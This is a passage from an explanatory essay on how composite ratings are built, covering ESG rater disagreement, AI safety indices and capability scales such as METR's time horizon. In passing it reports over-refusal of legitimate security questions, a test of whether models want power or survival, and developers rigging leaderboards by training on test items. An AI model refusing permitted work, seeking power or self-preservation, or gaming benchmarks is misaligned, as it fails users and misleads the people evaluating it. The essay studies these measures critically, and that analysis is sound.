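| Industry-adjusted score | 8.0 (AA) | 2.0 (B) | 8.0 |
| Unmanaged risk (lower is better) | 31.2 (high) | 15.2 (low) | 31.2 |

The oil company looks far better than the software company by rank or industry-adjusted score, and far worse by unmanaged risk. An investor who has already decided to buy oil shares needs a comparison with other oil companies, while one assessing the risk of a whole portfolio needs the unmanaged risk. In the last column, the oil company loses more than half of its rank score without doing anything worse, while its industry-adjusted score stays the same until MSCI updates the benchmarks.

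Industry adjustment preserves the order of companies within an industry but not between industries, because each industry has its own goalposts. A software company that dealt with 50% of its manageable risk would score 10, while the oil company scores 8.0 for dealing with 60%. A threshold on the adjusted scores can therefore select a set of companies that no single threshold on the unadjusted figures could.

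### Six raters and 924 companies

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured how much ESG raters disagree and why. They compared the 2014 ratings of Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, MSCI and KLD (an older rater that MSCI had bought) for the 924 companies that all six covered. The correlation between two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. Some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth scored below average with other raters.

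(Sustainalytics introduced its unmanaged-risk rating only in 2018, so the study doesn't show how far that scale departs from the others.)

To find the sources of disagreement, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators that the six raters used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They kept an indicator separate if only one rater used it. They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category and found the category weights that best reproduced the rater's published ratings. These reconstructions explained between 79% (MSCI) and 99% (KLD) of the variation in the ratings.

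They could then split the difference between any two raters' ratings into three parts. Scope is the part due to categories that only one rater covers. Measurement is the part that would remain on shared categories if both raters' category scores had the same weights. The rest is due to the raters' different weights.

| Raters compared | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
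| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |

The negative figure means that differences in weights partly offset other differences. The exact split depends on the method. With an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. In 2017 data without KLD, measurement was also the largest source of disagreement.

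Raters disagreed even about facts on the public record. For example, the correlation between raters was only 0.59 on whether the same person runs a company and chairs its board. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions. Part of the reason seems to be a halo effect, in which a rater who scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others. This effect accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores.

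### How much of the disagreement is due to rescaling?

Most of the disagreement between raters comes from what they measure and how, and little comes from how they weight it. The study is therefore weak evidence about rescaling alone.

Berg and colleagues gave every rater's scores the same mean and standard deviation before comparing them, so differences in the unit or zero of the final ratings did not affect the comparison. Goalposts for individual categories could still matter, because they affect how much each category counts. But the reconstruction measures weights per standard deviation of each category's scores, so this effect is mostly counted under weights. The 6% attributed to weights therefore includes much of the effect of goalposts as well as that of the raters' chosen weights.

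Conversions that change the relative sizes of gaps between values, such as percentile ranks and bands, fall mostly under measurement, together with differences in data sources and judgement. Most raters don't share their raw data, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the conversions from the effect of those other differences.

A rough calculation suggests that rescaling the final ratings can't explain much of the disagreement between raters. Suppose two raters put all companies in the same order, but one reports percentile ranks and the other's scores follow a bell curve. The correlation between them would be about 0.98, far above the 0.54 that the study found. Scores for a single company could still differ a lot. Refinitiv's highest score in the sample is about one standard deviation above its average, while KLD's highest is about four, so if both raters picked the same company as the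 best, their scores for it would be about three standard deviations apart. Rescaling the indicators before adding them up could have a larger effect, because it can change the order of the companies.

The raters have different priorities, even though weights account for only a small share of the disagreement between their ratings. KLD gave most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, and Moody's ESG to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. As with the HDI, changing the weights has a limited effect when the components rise and fall together. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the rating.

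### Refinitiv's rewritten scores

A change of method at a single rater comes closer to testing the effect of scoring choices. In April 2020, Refinitiv revised its method and also rescored past years with the new version. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) uses Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018 and again in September 2020. It therefore has two scores for each of 29,828 company-years (one company in one year).

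Refinitiv announced two main changes. It weighted the indicators differently by industry, and it counted a company's unanswered yes-or-no questions as 0 instead of 0.5, to encourage companies to disclose more.

How a rating scores missing answers is a choice about normalisation, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rating is the average of ten such questions, where yes is the good answer. One company answers yes to five, no to one and leaves four blank, and another answers yes to six and no to four. When a blank scores 0 instead of 0.5, the first company drops from 0.7 to 0.5, below the second company, which stays at 0.6. The new rule also discards information, because a company that admits to having no policy on child labour now gets the same 0 as one that didn't answer.

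The median overall score fell by 18%, and the median environmental score by 44%. Many companies also changed places:

| Comparison of old and new overall scores | Share of company-years |
|---|---|
| Moved to a different tenth of the ranking | 59% |
| Moved by at least two tenths | 16% |
| In the top tenth, and still there | 70% |
| In the bottom tenth, and still there | 69% |
| In the top quarter, and still there | 82% |

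The rewriting also changed the apparent link between ratings and stock returns, even though both tests used the same shares and returns. With the old scores, companies with a high average of the environmental and social scores did no better on the stock market in the following year than others (coefficient 0.001, t-statistic 0.06). With the new scores, shares in a company one standard deviation above the average returned 0.94 percentage points more per year, and the link was statistically significant (coefficient 0.031, t-statistic 2.43).

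Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for the ratings and prefer ones that predict returns. In the new version, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year. This pattern doesn't prove intent, because anybody choosing industry weights in 2020 already knew which issues had mattered since 2011, and hindsight alone could have produced a similar result. Either way, an investor who tested a strategy on the new scores would have seen a profit that nobody could have earned with the scores available at the time.

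The episode also does not show the effect of normalisation alone, because the weights and some of the underlying data changed too. Between downloads in November 2019 and February 2021, Refinitiv added, deleted or altered 44% of the company-years of data on direct carbon emissions.

A later comparison is more suggestive. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, mostly by small amounts, although the raw data changed for only 6% of company-years. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner conclude that most of the score changes came from how Refinitiv combined the data. They consider this consistent with a commercial motive, because outsiders can't easily check such changes. But percentile ranks could produce much of the same pattern without such a motive, because adding one company or correcting its data also changes other companies' scores.

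To isolate the effect of normalisation, one would have to keep the raw data and weights fixed and change only the conversion. An invented case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten companies have injury rates between 1.0 and 1.1 per thousand workers and emissions between 10 and 1,000 tonnes. Company X has the fewest injuries and the highest emissions, and company Y the reverse. With percentile ranks and equal weights, X and Y tie at 50 out of 100, because a difference of 0.1 injuries per thousand workers counts as much as a hundredfold difference in emissions. With fixed goalposts of 0 and 10 injuries and 0 and 1,000 tonnes, X scores 45 and Y scores 94.

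### Fund screens, pay and index membership

The rewriting lowered the median Refinitiv score in the sample from about 50 to 40, so a fund with a fixed threshold of 50 would have had to reject many companies it had previously accepted. An index of the best-rated tenth of companies would have stayed the same size, but about 30% of its members would have been different. Converting the threshold to the new scores couldn't have prevented this change in membership, because the order of the companies had changed.

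Using scores to set executive pay is more delicate, because a contract may reward executives when the score rises. The rewriting reversed the direction of at least one year-to-year change in the score for 61.8% of companies, for example from an improvement to a decline. If the score is a percentile rank, executives can also lose a bonus because competitors improved. Berg and colleagues warn that executives may aim for one rater's target and neglect other important issues.

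Companies seem to respond to what raters reward, though not always in a useful way. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia studied what happened after a rater put more emphasis on particular criteria. The improvements companies reported appeared cosmetic, and there was no evidence that they predicted real changes in behaviour.

### What the EU requires raters to disclose

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026. It lets raters choose their method but requires them to explain it. According to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), a notice from the EU's financial markets regulator, third parties may publish a rater's ESG ratings after 2 November 2026 only if the rater has applied or registered under the new rules and appears in the public register.

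| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Whether the rating is absolute or relative | The public |
| Industry classification | The public |
| Weights of the environmental, social and governance parts | The public |
| Main indicators and how the rater weights them | Users and rated companies |
| Reasons when a material change of method or data moves a rating | Users and rated companies |
| Policy on revising historical data | Users and rated companies |
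| Data that the rater holds about a company | That company, on request |
| Goalposts or other normalisation formula | No item names it |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) requires raters to explain what each rating category means in absolute or relative terms. Under the draft in ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025), raters would also say whether a relative rating compares a company with its industry, its region or some other group. This would show an investor why the fictional oil company can be the best in its industry and still have a high level of unmanaged risk. But a percentile rank and an industry-adjusted score are both relative, so the label "relative" alone doesn't show whether the sizes of the gaps between scores mean anything.

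The rules on changes of method address part of what happened at Refinitiv. A user whose holding is downgraded because of a new method should now learn why. ESMA's draft also requires each method to have a version number. Users of the Perspective API never had one.

The most specific public disclosure requirement about the rating formula covers its weights. Weights were the smallest source of disagreement in *Aggregate Confusion*, and they are hard to interpret without the goalposts, the values that are mapped to 0 and 1. Raters may also withhold trade secrets. However, the European Parliament and Council require them to keep records for at least five years, in enough detail for somebody to replicate each rating. A supervisor with access to those records could recalculate the ratings, changing only the normalisation.

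## Composite safety scores for AI models

Unlike most ESG raters, several makers of AI safety scores publish enough for anyone to check the arithmetic and try another method.

### The Systemic Risk Index

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026, grades AI models and the companies that make them. It covers four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under these risks and ran 1,188 test items on 18 models.

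The published test questions may be in models' training data, so answers to the originals don't count towards the score. Instead, the model receives each item in four altered forms: reworded, in a more formal or casual tone, with a different framing, and with a follow-up asking it to reconsider. A fifth form puts the request inside an invented work situation, with documents and pressure to finish a task. Where a benchmark has no answer key or fixed scoring rule, two judge models grade the answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

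Users can switch between an average over these forms and a worst case, which averages the lowest score for each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 | 53.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
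| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Across the 18 models, the worst-case score is 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than the average. The ranking hardly changes, with only five of the 153 pairs of models swapping places. But a buyer who required a score of at least 70 would accept 13 models based on the average and two based on the worst case.

Averaging hides how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a request. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have nearly the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower, so wording affects its answers much more.

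The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the worst-case score falls as more forms of each request are tested. If a model had an independent 10% chance of failing each form, it would average 90, but its worst-case score would be 59 with five forms and 35 with ten. Mistakes in the test also affect a worst-case score more than an average, because one faulty rewrite or one harsh grade can determine the score for an item. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of altered requests still tested the original harm, but only 67% did in the manipulation category.

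The average also depends on how the forms are weighted. The invented work situation counts as much as the other four forms combined, which puts Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of Qwen 3.7 Flash by 73.7 to 72.3. If all five forms counted equally, Qwen would lead by about 77.1 to 74.6.

The judge models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models take the top five places. The judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but that comparison covered only about 95 answers, too few to rule out a bias towards models from the same two companies.

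### What an overall grade hides

The dashboard also gives each company a score. The table shows the worst-case figures.

| Company | Overall | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 (B+) | 85.7 (A-) | 73.3 (B) | 75.4 (B+) | 59.8 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 67.5 (B) | 82.4 (A-) | 67.9 (B) | 64.4 (B-) | 55.4 (C+) |
| xAI | 59.6 (C+) | 65.4 (B-) | 71.2 (B) | 60.2 (B-) | 41.4 (C-) |
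| Z.ai | 59.3 (C+) | 62.8 (B-) | 61.1 (B-) | 65.0 (B-) | 48.1 (C) |
| Google | 50.9 (C) | 60.9 (B-) | 52.3 (C) | 52.9 (C) | 37.4 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 48.3 (C) | 53.6 (C+) | 47.8 (C) | 52.9 (C) | 39.1 (D+) |
| Meta | 33.9 (D+) | 37.5 (D+) | 34.3 (D+) | 32.5 (D) | 31.3 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 (D) | 29.2 (D) | 23.5 (D-) | 38.8 (D+) | 35.0 (D+) |
| Mistral | 17.9 (F+) | 9.4 (F) | 10.2 (F) | 25.2 (D-) | 26.7 (D) |

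xAI's C+ combines a B for cyber offence with a C- for manipulation, 30 points lower. The contrasts are sharper inside the categories. Google's B- for CBRN averages two benchmarks. On HarmBench, which makes direct requests for chemical or biological harm, Google scores 97.2, more than any other company. On SOSBench, which asks for help specific enough to be of practical use, it scores 24.6. A B- describes neither result.

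Manipulation is the weakest category for seven of the nine companies, but this may be partly due to the tests. One test compares the approval ratings that models give to democratic and autocratic leaders. Every company scores between 40.5 and 47.9 on it, which pulls all the manipulation grades towards the middle. There is no evidence that a 45 on this test is as worrying as a 45 on a test about weapons.

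The published figures match a plain average of the four category scores, each of which is an average of that category's graded tests. Loss of control has one graded test, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants things like power, resources or survival, while manipulation has eleven. The loss-of-control test therefore makes up a quarter of the overall score, eleven times the weight of each manipulation test. If all 17 graded tests counted equally, Z.ai would lead xAI by 53.1 to 50.6 instead of trailing slightly.

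A model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe in the cyber category. The dashboard therefore also shows how well models handle legitimate security questions, though the result doesn't affect the grade. Mistral scores highest on these questions, at 98.8, and Anthropic lowest, at 54.6, almost exactly the reverse of the overall ranking. A customer choosing an assistant for a security team would want both numbers.

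The fifteen grades, from F- to A+, have fixed boundaries, so adding a model doesn't change the grades of the others. The published grades fit bands of equal width, about 6.7 points. Anthropic's 73.5 overall is a B+ and its 73.3 for cyber offence is a B, so a 0.2-point difference can look meaningful.

### Blending safety with capability

Users of the dashboard can also make a model's capability count against it. If $s$ is the safety score and $c$ the model's score on a capability index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the blended score is

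$$s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

A slider sets the weight $w$. At 0 only the safety tests count, and at 1 the least capable model gets the best grade.

As with other geometric means, the ranking depends on where each factor is zero. The factor $100-c$ reaches zero at a capability score of 100, which is simply the top of the current set of tests. Suppose a new edition of the capability index has harder tests that halve everyone's score. With $w$ at 0.5, two invented models would trade places:

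| | Model X | Model Y | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 73 | 55 | X |
| Blended score, with capability at 60 and 40 | 54 | 57 | Y |
| Blended score, with capability at 30 and 20 | 71 | 66 | X |

Oddly, the formula also penalizes capability in a model with a perfect safety score. A model has to be both willing and able to cause harm, so one that never helped with anything harmful would pose little risk of misuse, however capable it was. But with equal weights, a model with a perfect safety score and a capability of 60 gets 63, the same as a model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 20. Some penalty for capability is still defensible, because no test covers every harm, and a more capable model can do more damage when it fails in an untested way. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider to show how much a rating depends on this judgement, and they don't recommend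 a weight.

### Letter grades averaged as numbers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. It grades the companies' safety practices, such as whistleblowing policies and testing before release, as well as their models' behaviour.

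Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers as American universities do, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, averages the six domains, and converts the result back to a letter.

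Letter grades are ordinal, and the university scale spaces them unevenly. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except that an F is 0.7 below a D-. Suppose two reviewers give one company a D+ and an F, and give another company two D- grades. The second company has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. If an F counted as 0.4, in line with the other steps, the first would have the higher average, 0.85 to 0.70. The value of an F matters in this index because a third of the published domain grades are Fs. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't test whether another spacing would change the ranking.

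Converting the averages back to letters also loses information. Alibaba Cloud's published letters are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, and better in governance, where it has a D- and Z.ai has an F. Yet Z.ai ranks higher, with a score of 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. Z.ai must have higher averages in other domains where the two companies have the same letter.

OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the index grades it C in its table but C+ in its text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, also gave OpenAI a C, with a score of 2.10. The letter grade therefore doesn't show the rise of 0.18, though the indicators changed between the two indexes.

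Comparisons between domains also need care, because different reviewers graded different domains. The institute says the industry is weakest in existential safety, the domain that covers companies' plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. This may well be true, but stricter reviewers could also have lowered the grades in that domain.

The two indices put the same companies in first, second, eighth and ninth place, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.75. They disagree most about xAI, which comes third with a C+ in the Systemic Risk Index and seventh with an F in the AI Safety Index. As with ESG ratings, much of the difference probably comes from what each index covers. xAI's models refuse many dangerous requests in tests, while reviewers faulted the company for large-scale generation of sexual images of children and for showing no evidence of a meaningful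 safety team. Meta gets a D+ in both, which places it seventh in the Systemic Risk Index and fourth in the AI Safety Index.

### Ratings and blanks in the AI Pluralism Index

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which measures how much the people affected by an AI system can shape it. The index gives equal weight to participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. It scores yes-or-no indicators as 1 or 0, and converts ratings of 0 (no evidence), 1 (partial evidence) and 2 (verified strong practice) to 0, 0.5 and 1. A partial audit therefore counts half as much as a full one, although nothing shows that it is worth half.

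Counts, such as the number of languages a product supports, use a logarithm with clipping:

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\log(1+c)}{\log(1+c_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the 95% quantile in the current edition of the index. Freezing it for each edition keeps scores stable only within that edition, although Mushkani gives it as the reason scores are comparable across editions. A product with 10 languages scores 0.61 if $c_{\text{ref}}$ is 50 and 0.52 if it rises to 100 in the next edition, so somebody has to rescore the old data before comparing editions.

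Unlike Refinitiv's scores, the index makes missing evidence visible. Mushkani calculates three versions: one counts unknowns as 0, one leaves them out, and one counts them as 1. He also reports coverage, the share of indicators for which there is evidence.

In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20 with unknowns left out, but coverage was only about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If coverage was the same in all four parts, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so the evidence doesn't establish which company is more pluralistic. The scores also depend heavily on whether a coder records a missing document as a known 0 or as unknown. If a company has full marks on two indicators and no documents for eight others, it scores 0.2 when the missing documents count as 0, and 1.0 when they count as unknown and are left out.

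### Severity and exposure in the underlying benchmarks

An index built from benchmarks inherits their weaknesses. Few of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed grade severity, and only 79 base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Nearly all include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Readers can't tell what a difference of ten points means unless they know whether severity levels represent equal steps, steeply growing harm or a catastrophic threshold, and Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state this.

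Failure rates also omit how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
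| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The last column is the product of the other figures. The paper's products for the last two rows, equivalent to 1,150 and 120, don't match its inputs.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800. Sexual content produces about six times as many failures as violence, even though violence has the lowest refusal rate. The estimate assumes that the model fails as often on ordinary users' requests as on test prompts, and it doesn't account for how bad each failure is.

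A model's safety score describes its behaviour per request, so a regulator who cares about total harm also needs the number of requests. In Yu and colleagues' test of responses to teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts. The researchers estimated about 14 times as much total harm from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

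### HELM's change of rule and the rigging of leaderboards

Stanford's HELM was designed to test language models on many tasks with many metrics, which *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM at first ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beat on each task, averaged over the tasks. In 2025, a new version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score.

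*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises why HELM adopted win rates and later dropped them. HELM adopted them because its tasks used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales is problematic. It dropped them because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, and because tiny differences in score can have large effects. If ten models are within 0.01 of one another on one of ten tasks, a model that gains 0.01 can go from last to first on that task. This raises its mean win rate by 0.1 but its mean score by only 0.001.

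The mean score solves both problems, but it assumes that a gain of 0.01 is worth the same on every task. Whether that is true depends on which values each metric maps to 0 and 1.

Gordienko and colleagues also consider how easily a developer could cheat. They imagine that a developer trains a model on the test questions for some tasks and it gets a perfect score on them, while nothing else changes. They calculate the smallest number of tasks that would put the model in first place, and repeat this for every model on two sets of capability tests, MMLU (22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (4,507 models). The table gives the number for the median model.

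| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The number of tests a model must cheat on to rank first depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose eleven models take five tests. The leader scores 0.8 on each, the cheater would score 0.7 on each without cheating, and the other nine fall in between. Perfect scores on two tests raise the cheater's mean to 0.82, putting it first. With the median or pairwise majority, it needs perfect scores on three tests. With mean win rate it needs all five, because a perfect score counts as only one win over each rival per test, whatever the margin. Ignoring the size of the gaps loses information, but it also limits how much a model can gain by cheating on a single test.

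Stronger models need to cheat on fewer tasks to reach first place. Under the mean score, three of the 22 MMLU models (14%) could get there by cheating on five subjects or fewer. Under majority or mean win rate, only one could, and it must be the model already in first place. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to cheat on is computationally hard in general under mean win rate. This offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software solved the problem for both sets of tests.

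Real cheating is more complicated than the study assumes, since leaked test questions may raise a score only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. A developer could also manipulate win rates by submitting extra models. The tests measured capability, but the same reasoning applies to safety scores that use a mean, including the Systemic Risk Index. The index's altered questions provide some defence, because a model that has memorised the original refusals must still recognise the request in a new form.

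### The case for publishing these scores

The builders of these indices know many of the objections. Their main defence is that the alternative is worse, because journalists, officials and the public already hear claims about AI safety, often from reports in which companies chose the benchmarks and the aggregation rule themselves. Many public leaderboards show only a final number, but Emmerson and colleagues built a dashboard where anyone can switch from the average to the worst case, change the weight of capability and trace a grade back to its benchmarks. They released the code and data so that people who disagree with their choices can change them, and they say that the index doesn't certify any model as safe.

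The Future of Life Institute argues that companies' safety pledges need outside verification, and it publishes the evidence its reviewers saw. Mushkani publishes the coding rules and scripts, and lets anyone challenge a rating. For purchasing decisions, he recommends the version that counts unknowns as 0, with a minimum score for each part.

This is a strong defence of publication. The dashboard shows Google's score of 24.6 on SOSBench, which nobody could have worked out from a grade of C. The only evidence here on whether visible assumptions also lead people to read the scores correctly is a small survey.

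Emmerson and colleagues let 21 volunteers explore the dashboard and then asked how far they agreed with 13 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answered 4 or 5.

| Statement | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 of 21 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 of 21 |
| The dashboard encourages me to check how other settings change the ranking | 15 of 21 |
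| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 of 21 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show that an organisation is safe | 12 of 21 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 of 21 |

The participants were a convenience sample, and they had just used a tool designed to make its limits visible. Someone who sees only "B+" in a news article hasn't had that help. Participants also judged their own understanding, which the survey didn't test, so some of the 20 who said they knew what the score represents may have been wrong.

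## Capability scales as a basis for limits on AI

Some proposals would limit how capable AI models may become, not just how they behave. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI companies should compare their progress on a common measure and base shared safety standards on it. A company could then promise not to pass a certain level until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

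Such a promise requires a scale of capability, and people in the debate have mostly used three. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an estimate of general ability based on benchmark scores. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, calculates its index (ECI) from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, so a plain average would reward models that took easy ones. Epoch instead assumes that model $m$ scores

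$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

on benchmark $b$, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its steepness, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it 1 unit below.

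The zero point and unit of a capability scale are conventions. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

The distances between models depend on both their measured benchmark scores and the S-shaped curve, which is an assumption. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 99% on a single benchmark. The table shows the distances between them under the logistic curve that Epoch uses and under two other S-shaped curves.

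| Curve | Gap from 50% to 88% | Gap from 88% to 99% | Second gap relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.3 times |
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.98 times |
| Cauchy | 2.53 | 29.3 | 11.6 times |

The effect on the real index is smaller, because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap and most models score in the middle range on some of them. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is very critical of such scales, but it reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks. It concludes that a different curve would change the details but not the broad picture.

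Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model. It also warns that if developers optimise for particular benchmarks, its index overestimates their models' capabilities.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length $t$. METR then has each AI model try every task several times and fits

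$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if $\beta$ is 1 and 4 hours if $\beta$ is 2.

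Human times and success rates are measured, though not very precisely. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The shape of the curve is again an assumption, and so is the idea that human time is the right measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

These assumptions matter most for strong models, because the suite has few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

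In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Since a strictly better record can produce a lower score, even the order of two models' horizons isn't completely reliable.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

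### Pretraining loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. One gives the model some text it hasn't seen, notes the probability $p_i$ it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

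$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Calculating this number does not require fitting a curve. If the text and the way of dividing it into tokens are fixed, the scale has no arbitrary unit or zero. Using it to measure capability assumes that a model that predicts this text better is more capable.

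Loss and perplexity depend on how the text is divided into tokens, though. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 200. If one model's system splits the passage into 200 tokens, the loss is 1.0 and the perplexity 2.72. If another system splits it into 160 longer tokens, the loss is 1.25 and the perplexity 3.49, although both models gave the passage the same probability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would avoid the problem.

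| Scale | What people measure | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark scores | The curve that turns scores into distances, and that the benchmarks represent general capability |
| Time horizon | Human task times and AI success rates | The curve, and that human time represents difficulty for AI |
| Pretraining loss | Probabilities assigned to real text | That predicting this text represents capability |

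### Limits on a level and on a trend

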